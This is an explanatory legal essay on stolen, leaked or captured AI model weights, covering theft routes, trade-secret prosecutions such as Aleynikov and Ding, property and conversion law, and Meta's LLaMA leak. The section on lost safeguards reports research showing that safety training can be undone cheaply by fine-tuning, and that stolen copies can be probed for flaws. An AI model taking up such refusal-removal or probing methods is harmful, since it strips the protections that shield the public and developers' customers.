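# The legal status of stolen or captured AI model weights run by a hostile party

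## What model weights are and what changes when a hostile party runs them

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model uses to compute its output. The developer sets them through training, a long computation that adjusts billions of these numbers until the model predicts its training text well. The developer then saves the weights as files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

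The legal question is which rules bind a party that runs stolen or captured weights against the wishes of the developer or its government. This party, the hostile operator, may be a state, a company or a criminal group. Courts have decided little or nothing about the stolen weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, so lawyers have to reason from disputes over things that partly resemble weights, such as source code that an employee took or an enemy's patents in wartime.

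### What is in the files

A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens. Software turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by large tables of numbers called weights, layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights file contains only numbers, with no sentences or instructions, and the model's abilities depend on all those numbers together.

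To run the weights, the holder also needs a description of the model's design (how many layers, of what size), the list of tokens, and a program that does the multiplying. For open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, all of this is free to download. Someone who steals closed weights, which the developer keeps secret, may have to steal the design as well or work it out from the shapes of the tables. A skilled engineer would probably find this only a minor obstacle.

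AI models vary in how open they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access. These range from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data anyone can download and use without restriction. A model still counts as closed if the public can talk to it through an app or customers can send it requests from their own software, because the files stay on the developer's machines. Open-weight models can also come with conditions. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models under a restrictive licence.

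Weight files are small for what they cost to make. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Whoever copies the files avoids the expense of training the model and bears only the expense of running it. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, and running the model takes about two per weight for every token it handles. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or roughly 8 × 10²³ operations. Generating one token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, so the training run used about as much computation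 as generating six trillion tokens.

A hostile party that has the weights still needs hardware to run them. The weights have to sit in the memory of AI chips while the model runs. If they take up 140 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight, the operator needs at least two chips, since one common data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes. Storing each weight in four bits reduces the total to 35 gigabytes, at some loss of quality. Developers of frontier models mostly do not publish their sizes, but a single copy may well need one or more full servers of such chips, and renting the model out to thousands of customers at once takes a good part of a data centre. An operator without its own chips has to find someone who will let it use theirs.

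### What the developer loses

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's model works as well as before and its customers notice nothing. However, the developer is no longer the only party able to run the model. Because no file goes missing, the developer may take a long time to discover the theft.

It cannot get that position back by technical means. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no way to withdraw all the copies once weights are public; hosting sites can delete theirs, which stops casual users, but a motivated person can keep a private copy or find one elsewhere. Some people already organise to keep copies available. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only site of that name for sharing open-weight models by BitTorrent, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. At the end of November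 2026 its catalogue held 33 entries, about 936 gigabytes, and a member who shared a model with only one remaining copy earned credit at four times the normal rate. The original download pages for these models were all still up, so the site is a precaution so far, but the same method would work for stolen files.

A developer can stop someone who has stolen access to a hosted model by revoking the stolen credentials, but a party running stolen weights needs no credentials. In what security researchers call LLMjacking, criminals steal the credentials that let a company use a hosted model and resell that use to others. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some victims before the access was revoked.

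Most of the developer's safeguards are also lost when a hostile party runs the weights. Some were never in the files, such as server filters that screen requests and answers, records that staff can search for abuse, and the power to close an account. Others are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the files can retrain it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing, using a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Yang and colleagues needed about a hundred examples to undo safety training. Qi and colleagues found that further training weakens the refusals even when the material is harmless, so an operator could weaken them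 by accident. Zhan and colleagues removed the refusals from a closed model, though they did so through its developer's customisation service, which the developer could shut down.

Since Llama 2's release, developers have looked for defences that still work once a model's weights are public. On the evidence Bengio and colleagues collect, the most effective is removing dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for a malicious user to recover once the refusals are gone. They put it at ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of the newer techniques on the open-weight models it released in August 2025 and reported that versions deliberately retrained for harm stayed below its thresholds for high capability. The developer of a closed model has less reason to accept the loss of useful abilities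 because it can rely on server-side filters, and a thief would then get the dangerous knowledge along with the refusals. Removing refusals is already routine. Of the 33 entries in the LibreAGI catalogue, 23 are models whose refusals somebody had already removed.

Bengio and colleagues point out that a hostile operator does not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push established companies towards caution. The operator can also take its time studying the files for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. An exact copy should work better for this than a similar model, and the flaws it exposed would put the developer's customers at risk.

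### Four ways to obtain a model's abilities

Theft is the most familiar way for a hostile party to get model weights. An outsider breaks into the developer's systems, or an employee with access copies the files and takes them out. Specialists worry most about theft by states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. The top-ranked item was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

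In a leak, somebody with access, lawful or not, puts the files where anyone can download them. The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A leak creates an unknown number of holders, most of whom had no part in the original breach.

Physical capture means taking the machine that holds the files. It matters most for models that armed forces or companies run on their own hardware, outside the developer's data centres. It can fail if the owner has encrypted the disk, because the captor then needs the key or has to copy the weights from the chips' memory while the model is running. Protection against physical capture is still incomplete, and the ten most important priorities in Gekker and colleagues' ranking include hardware that shields weights during use and a tamper-resistant module to store them in.

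Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its files. The operator sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains a different model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes it as a way to capture a model's outputs and understand its reasoning in order to train another. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). Bills in the US Congress deal with distillation separately because the original weights never leave the developer's servers and the new model has its own weights.

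### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. One incident since then comes close. LLaMA's weights are usually described as leaked rather than stolen.

Fireworks AI is a US company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 9 November 2026 it published new findings about two break-ins the previous month. Greig reports that the first was discovered on 6 October and attributes the break-in to a well-known criminal group seeking money. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, intruders got into a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and from there into the machines. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, Fireworks confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets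 and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists the unfinished model weights of a few customers among the data the intruders accessed.

The accounts disagree on which break-in exposed the models. Bloomberg links them to the one in early October, while Greig links the AI-related data to the second. It is also unclear whether the intruders copied usable files or only had access to them. At least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, so some of the unfinished files may have been customised versions of models that anyone can download. According to DoNews, the attackers wanted access credentials to resell. This may well be a theft of weights, and it is the closest thing to a confirmed one, but it is very different from a hostile state running a frontier developer's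 best model.

The thin record may not mean that thefts are rare. A theft that leaves the original in place is easy to miss, a state that succeeded would have strong reasons to keep it secret, and the victim might prefer secrecy too. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they note other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. Apart from whatever the law requires, some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

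### A running example

No real case has all the features that matter, so the example here is invented. A US developer keeps the weights of its best model closed. A thief, who may be a hacker or an employee, copies them from the developer's servers and gives them to a military institute in a hostile state. The institute retrains the model to stop refusing requests and uses it for its own work. It also rents the model to customers through a cloud company in a third country, and that company runs a copy on its chips.

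The thief broke into American servers, or abused a job that gave access to them, and may never run the model. The institute is the hostile operator. It is part of a foreign state and runs files that someone else took. The cloud company stole nothing and may not know where the files came from, but it has business and assets that other governments can reach. The developer still has its model and wants the others to stop.

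In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) named the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three emergencies the US government should prepare for. They urged the government to ensure that protections were in place before such models existed, because a theft could seriously weaken its ability to respond afterwards.

In a wartime variant of this example, US forces run the same model at a field base, on their own server, under a licence from the developer. Enemy troops overrun the base and take the server without any hacking. The model is running when they take it, so encryption does not protect the weights. The server was public property, but the weights, if anyone owns them, belong to a private company.

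Existing law offers five categories into which the files might fall:

- Property. If weights are a thing that a person can own, then taking them may be theft, and the owner may have a claim to get them back.
- Trade secret. This is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The wrong is misappropriation: acquiring, disclosing or using the secret by improper means, or knowing that somebody so obtained it.
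- Controlled technology. Governments list items that nobody may send abroad, or to particular foreign parties, without a licence. For US civilian items that also have military uses, the list belongs to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs.
- Weapon. Laws on arms restrict who may make, hold or transfer certain objects, and sometimes the technical files for making them.
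- War booty. A state may lawfully take and use enemy public property that it captures in an armed conflict.

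## Is a copied file stolen property? The Aleynikov and Ding prosecutions

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, but criminal law on theft developed to deal with thieves who carry things away. Two American prosecutions of programmers have tested how far that law applies to copying. Sergey Aleynikov copied trading software from the bank Goldman Sachs in 2009, and Linwei Ding copied documents about AI data centres from Google in 2022 and 2023. The files were confidential but did not include model weights, and both employers still had them afterwards.

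### The Goldman Sachs upload

Aleynikov wrote code for Goldman's high-frequency trading system, which bought and sold securities in fractions of a second. In April 2009 he accepted a job at Teza Technologies, a Chicago start-up whose founder expected it to have its own working system within six months. Building one from scratch usually takes a team years. Goldman paid him $400,000 a year, and Teza offered more than $1 million.

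On his last day at Goldman Sachs, Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the bank's code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. Then he deleted the encryption program and the history of his commands. He downloaded the code at home in New Jersey and took parts of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive. The FBI arrested him at Newark airport when he flew back.

Prosecutors charged Aleynikov under three federal laws. The trial judge dismissed the computer intrusion charge because Goldman had given him access to the code, and the law did not cover misuse of permitted access. A jury convicted him on the other two charges, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In February 2012 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed both convictions. It explained its reasons two months later in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012).

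One conviction was under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move "goods, wares, merchandise" worth $5,000 or more across a state or national border, knowing they were stolen. Relying on older decisions, the judges held that the Act applies only when the thief takes something physical from the owner. In 1966 the same court had upheld convictions over photocopied instructions for making drugs, but said the Act would presumably not cover a thief who memorised a secret formula and wrote it down after crossing the border. The Supreme Court refused in 1985 to apply the Act to bootleg records. Another appeals court refused to apply it to the codes that truckers used to collect money transfers. It called the codes "simply sequences of digits", a description that also fits a weights file.

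Aleynikov carried the code to Chicago on physical devices he owned, but the Act requires that the stolen item itself cross the border. The Second Circuit left open whether the Act would have applied if he had taken one of Goldman's discs. It came close to answering that question the next year in the case of Samarth Agrawal, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who had printed thousands of pages of its code. All three judges upheld his conviction under the same Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013).

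So an employee who takes an AI developer's drive containing model weights out of the building has probably stolen goods, while one who uploads the same weights has not. Nobody will steal weights by printing them, as Agrawal did with code, because at four characters per weight and 3,000 characters to a page, a model with 70 billion weights would fill about 93 million pages.

Aleynikov's other conviction was under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made it a federal crime to steal trade secrets. The Act covered intangible code, but only if the secret was in or related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman had never sold or licensed its trading system and had no plans to, so the judges found that the system did not meet this requirement. Cooley's *Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit Narrows Scope of Federal Laws* (2012), another law firm's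 note, warned that companies could no longer seek federal prosecution when somebody stole software that they ran only for themselves. This was a strange outcome, since much of the system's value came from Goldman's refusal to share it. Under the same reading, the Act would not have covered an AI model that a developer kept entirely in-house.

### Congress and New York respond

The Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act, which became law in December 2012, replaced the troublesome phrase. The secret must now relate to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" interstate or foreign commerce. A trading system that a bank uses on the stock exchanges meets that test, and so does a model that a developer rents to customers. A model that only the developer's own staff use would probably meet it too, if they use it to build products for sale.

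Congress did not amend the National Stolen Property Act, so uploading a stolen file still does not count as transporting stolen goods under it, at least in courts that follow *Aleynikov*.

Manhattan prosecutors charged Aleynikov again, this time under a 1967 state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. A jury convicted him on one count in 2015, but the trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that code on a server cannot be touched. An intermediate appeals court restored the verdict, and New York's highest court agreed in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018). The high court accepted that source code itself is intangible, but held that the copy on the German server was physical because it took up space on a hard drive. It also found enough evidence that Aleynikov meant to appropriate the use of the code, even though Goldman could still use it.

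The federal and state courts reached opposite results on the same upload, but their decisions are compatible. The federal Act requires a thief to take something tangible from the owner, while New York's law requires only that the thief make something tangible, which anyone who saves model weights to a disk has done. The New York ruling does not make the copy Goldman's property, and the disk belonged to whoever ran the server in Germany.

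### What ownership would add

Even if copying the file is a crime, whether the file is property still matters to a developer, mainly because property rights also apply against people who later obtain it without doing anything wrong.

A thief generally cannot pass on good title. If a stolen painting is sold through three dealers, the owner can usually recover it from the last buyer, even an honest one, although many countries make exceptions for purchases in good faith. But a company that innocently acquires a trade secret has committed no wrong until it learns, or should have learned, where the secret came from. In the running example, if the developer owned the copy on the cloud company's chips, it could demand that copy even if the company knew nothing of the theft.

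An owner can also ask a court to order the return of the property, not only to award money. This is less useful for weights, because the developer already has the file. The developer would want every other copy destroyed, and an order to hand over one copy achieves little if the holder has made another.

Finally, if a copied file counted as stolen property, the law on receiving stolen goods would apply. The National Stolen Property Act punishes people who receive or sell goods that have crossed a border after a theft, if they know of the theft. The Act would still apply after the file became public, whereas a leak can end trade secret protection, which depends on secrecy.

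Ownership of a thing is a right to exclude others from that thing, but the hostile operator has a separate copy on its own disk. To claim that copy, the developer would need a right over the pattern of numbers wherever anyone records it. Legislatures grant rights of that kind through copyright and patents, but with time limits and exceptions that a court would bypass if it treated every copied file as stolen property. The Supreme Court made a similar point in the bootleg records case, where it thought Congress had already set penalties for copyright infringement with some care.

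There is, however, a decent argument for treating a weights file as property. Courts hesitate to make information property partly because two people can arrive at the same idea independently, and an owner of the idea could then stop the other from using it. Nobody will independently arrive at the same 70 billion numbers, so a property right in one weights file would leave every competitor free to train its own model, even one that behaved the same way. This seems right, but it answers only one of the objections and does not explain how the developer has lost something it still has.

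### Rivalrous things and the conversion cases

Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 helps less than its name suggests, because it does not list which digital things count as property and leaves that to the courts. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things a person can physically possess, and rights a person can enforce only by going to court, such as debts. Cryptocurrency tokens are neither. Under the Act, a thing, including a digital one, can still be property even if it fits neither category.

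The Law Commission, the official body that proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, had recommended the change in 2023. It said a digital thing should be *rivalrous* to count as property, meaning that one person's use of it necessarily prevents or limits use by others. A bitcoin is rivalrous because its holder cannot spend it again after sending it to someone else. An ordinary digital file is not, since any number of people can use identical copies at once, and the Commission thought that such files would generally fail the test. Model weights can be copied and used in the same way. The Act does not use the word "rivalrous", so a judge could apply a looser test, but nothing in the Act encourages this.

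English criminal law is similar. Theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student obtained an exam paper before the exam, intending to read it and return it. The court held that the confidential information in it was not property that anyone could steal.

American courts have been more willing to protect intangible things through *conversion*, the civil wrong of treating another person's property as one's own. The best-known case is *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003). A fraudster had used a forged letter to get the registrar of sex.com to transfer the domain name to him, and the federal appeals court for California let the original owner sue the registrar for conversion. The court required that the interest be precisely defined, that somebody could have exclusive possession or control of it, and that the owner had a legitimate claim to that exclusivity.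 In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court allowed conversion claims over electronic records, saying that it should not matter whether a document is on paper or on a computer.

A developer could argue that its weights met the *Kremen* test until the moment of the theft. The facts of both cases are less helpful, though, because both owners had been shut out of their property. Kremen lost his domain name altogether, since only one person can hold it. Thyroff, an insurance agent, lost access to his own customer records and emails when his company took back the computer system he leased from it.

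*Pearson v. Dodd* (1969) is closer to a theft of weights. Former aides to Senator Thomas Dodd took documents from his office, copied them, put the originals back and gave the copies to newspaper columnists. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the columnists were not liable for conversion, because the senator had not lost the use of his files. The court left open that copying might be conversion when the law protects the information as property, as it does with trade secrets and literary works.

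Even if that exception covers weights, trade secret law still governs the claim in most states. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which displaces other civil claims over the same misappropriation, and many courts dismiss conversion claims on that ground. New York has not adopted the Act, and it has *Thyroff* as precedent, so it is probably the best place in the United States to argue that someone converted a weights file. Even there, trial courts have disagreed about whether copying alone is enough.

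Property law therefore seems a weak basis for a case about copied weights. Trade secret law fits far better because it protects the secrecy of information, and copying damages that secrecy.

### What Ding took from Google

The Economic Espionage Act's definition of a trade secret covers almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information, tangible or not, however its owner stores it. The information must be valuable because it is secret, reasonably guarded, and not something others can readily work out by proper means. Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that frontier model weights "comfortably satisfy these criteria". This is one practising lawyer's opinion, not a ruling, but it is hard to see a counter-argument for weights that a developer guards properly.

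The Ding case is the closest a criminal court has come to testing this question. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that from May 2022 he copied material from internal files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid detection for more than a year, but it would not have worked for a 140-gigabyte weights file.

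Within a month of the first upload, a Beijing start-up had offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. One of its documents contained a message to colleagues that they had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China in December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as if he were at work.

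Google noticed another upload that month and questioned Ding. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

The secrets fell into seven categories, all about the hardware and software for training and running AI models, not the models themselves: the design of Google's own AI chips, the servers built around them, the software that lets thousands of chips work as one computer, and a custom network card. Ding transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages in evidence. The smaller number may cover only the documents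 that prosecutors treated as trade secrets, which Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* puts at 105.

The indictment also shows what prosecutors offer as proof of "reasonable measures". Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, logged file transfers, required two-factor authentication, limited network access for staff travelling in China, and restricted the most sensitive files to employees who needed them for their work. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement. Ding got around most of these measures with a notes application, but the law requires only that they be reasonable, and the jury found that they were.

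### Benefit to a foreign government

Prosecutors charged Ding with two crimes, with seven counts of each, one for each category of trade secret. Both crimes cover anyone who knowingly steals a trade secret, or copies or sends one without authorisation, and anyone who receives, buys or possesses one knowing it was stolen. They differ mainly in what the offender must intend.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
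|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone except the owner, and the benefit must be economic | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one; any kind of benefit |
| Injury to the owner | The offender intends it or knows it will happen | No such element |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service used, or meant for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | No such element |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

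Ding first asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored the theft and he had not disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that he held that the crime requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to a foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he also called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the Chinese state rather than himself.

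In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that his lawyer had told the jurors in closing that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Not using or passing on the secrets is no defence to either crime if the defendant had the required intent, because the offence is complete once the thief has copied the secret.

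The espionage counts failed on the same point. Ding had copied the files by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he planned to do business with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. At a hearing after the trial, prosecutors argued that he already had such plans when he downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that the download itself was a theft.

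On 20 August 2026 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). There was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. The judge wrote that even in late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

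The evidence was stronger in an earlier case in the same federal district. Hao Zhang, an engineer, took designs for mobile phone components from two American companies, and after a four-day trial without a jury, a judge convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to the Justice Department, he had filed patents in his own name using the stolen information. Zhang had planned the business with Tianjin University, a Chinese state institution, which was more direct evidence of the Chinese government's involvement than a slide presentation.

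### The sentence and the appeal

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued in a memorandum that Google had suffered no actual loss and that Chhabria himself had found that Ding never used the documents to build anything. The difficulty about copies returned at sentencing because federal guidelines tie the punishment for theft largely to the size of the loss.

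On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) also reports two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, though Business Today puts the fine at $25,000. In 2020 a different judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski to 18 months for taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project. The judge called this "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Justice Department. President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he served any of the sentence.

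Ding's sentence is a poor guide to the sentence someone would receive for stealing weights. His documents were useful only to a team that could design chips and build a data centre around them, and his start-up was far from able to do that. Anyone with suitable hardware can load a weights file and use it immediately. The sentencing guidelines also let a judge measure the loss from a stolen secret by its development cost, which for a leading model is hundreds of millions of dollars.

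Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published in October 2026. The State Department imposed sanctions on his business network that month. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. If a higher court disagreed with Chhabria, it could restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

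### Charges in the running example

The thief is the easiest to charge. Copying the weights from the developer's servers is theft of a trade secret, whether a hacker or an employee does it. Only the hacker has clearly committed computer intrusion as well. An employee who had permission to open the files is in the same position as Aleynikov. The Supreme Court has since also held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not a crime under the intrusion law.

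Economic espionage should be easier to prove than it was against Ding, because the recipient is a military institute of a foreign state. If the thief copied the weights for the institute, the thief already had the required intent at the time of the theft. If the thief stole them first and found a buyer later, prosecutors should charge the handover as a separate crime and explain it to the jury. They can do so because the Economic Espionage Act lists sending a stolen secret as an offence.

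Officials at the institute commit a crime under the same Act if they knowingly receive the stolen weights, and commit conspiracy if they arranged the theft, even if they never accessed the developer's servers. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the conviction of Shan Shi, whose company needed a competitor's secrets to make oil-drilling equipment. The court found enough evidence that he had joined an agreement to acquire and use those secrets, and that he believed the documents he received contained trade secrets.

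The Act applies to foreigners abroad if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. If the institute commissioned the theft, the copying is such an act. The connection to the United States is weaker if the institute bought the files afterwards from a stranger, because it then received them entirely abroad, and its lawyers would argue that the theft was a separate crime that had already ended.

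These laws do not by themselves bring anyone to court. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies and with economic espionage, but none has stood trial. States rarely hand over officers for following orders. The institute could also claim immunity as part of a foreign state. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the US statute on foreign sovereign immunity does not protect a Turkish state-owned bank from prosecution, but it left open whether older common-law rules might. A military institute has a stronger claim to immunity under those rules than a bank does.

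To convict the cloud company of possessing a stolen secret, prosecutors must prove that it knew of the theft. Suspicion or carelessness is not enough. The civil standard is lower, and Tishler explains that a later recipient can be liable if it "knew or had reason to know" of the theft. The developer should therefore write to the company early and attach evidence, such as a comparison of the two models' outputs. If the company keeps running the model after such a letter, it will find it hard to claim it didn't know. Its executives may also travel to countries that extradite to the United States, and the company probably has bank accounts and suppliers there, which the institute may not have.

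Customers who rent the model are at little risk under this Act. They only send questions and receive answers, which the Act does not make a crime, and they never possess the weights. A customer who knowingly helped pay for the theft would be at greater risk.

After a conviction, the court could order the thief to forfeit their own copies, as prosecutors requested in Ding's indictment. The FBI got to Ding's files because he was still at home in California the day before his flight. Copies at the institute and on the cloud company's chips would remain there until someone who controls those machines removes them.

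## What an owner keeps after weights leak: Meta's LLaMA, 2023

After a leak, a developer cannot count the holders of its weights as it can in the running example, where they are a thief, an institute and a cloud company. The best-documented case is LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. The leak involved a research model that Meta had already given to outside academics, not a theft by a state, but it is still the best evidence of what a developer can do once strangers have its weights.

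### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and Meta approved access case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the files on the anonymous forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta did not deny the leak, but told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own page for the model, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

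Within days Meta was asking websites to take the files down. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a notice about llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. Meta claimed to be "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to the original repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

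These notices work without a court deciding that a copyright exists. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that promptly removes material after a notice is not liable for its users' infringement, so most sites comply. But the user can send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The torrent itself had no host to notify. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that people began to contest Meta's notices and that Meta gave up as the model spread.

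By then people were building on LLaMA. A week after the leak, a programmer published free software that ran it on a laptop. Stanford researchers made a chatbot called Alpaca by training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, and took their public demonstration down soon afterwards. The researchers may well have had Meta's permission to use the weights. To comply with the licence, another academic team published its chatbot, Vicuna, only as differences from LLaMA's weights. Users had to add these to the original weights, and nobody checked where users had got the originals.

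On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023) they complained of "seemingly minimal protections" and said Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers had received the weights and whether Meta had sent takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters. Six weeks later Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. No court ever ruled on the leak, probably because Meta had little reason to spend years suing people over an old model when it was giving away a better one.

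### Copyright in the numbers

Copyright would suit a developer best, because it binds people who never agreed to any terms and it survives publication. In the United States, however, it protects only works with a human author, and Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably have none. The US Copyright Office requires a person to have had "creative control" over a work and to have "actually formed" its expressive elements. It compares someone who prompts an AI model to a client who gives instructions to an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Engineers choose the data, the design and the training method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

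Another argument against copyright in the weights would apply even if a court found a human author. US copyright does not cover a procedure, process or method of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output.

A developer could reply that no programmer writes object code either. Object code is the ones and zeros a computer runs, which a program called a compiler generates from the programmer's code. American courts have treated copying it as infringement since Apple won a case in 1983. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of text a person composed. Weights are not translated from any such text. People write the training program, but training does not translate it into weights, and the same program run on other data would produce different ones.

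The developer could also base a copyright claim on its choice of training data, since a creative selection of material can be protected as a compilation. Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting whatever the internet offers is creative, and they note that the copyright would cover the selection, not necessarily a model trained on it. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024), however, calls it an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings makes the trainers authors. The argument is stronger for a small model trained on a hand-picked collection than for LLaMA, which was trained on a huge mass of web pages, books and code.

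No court seems to have ruled on whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author. The applicant in that case had named a machine as the only author, whereas a developer would name its engineers. The owner of an American work must also apply to register it and wait for the Copyright Office's decision before suing, so a developer would have to apply early. British law, by contrast, gives copyright in computer-generated literary works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them, but nobody has established that weights count as a literary work, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

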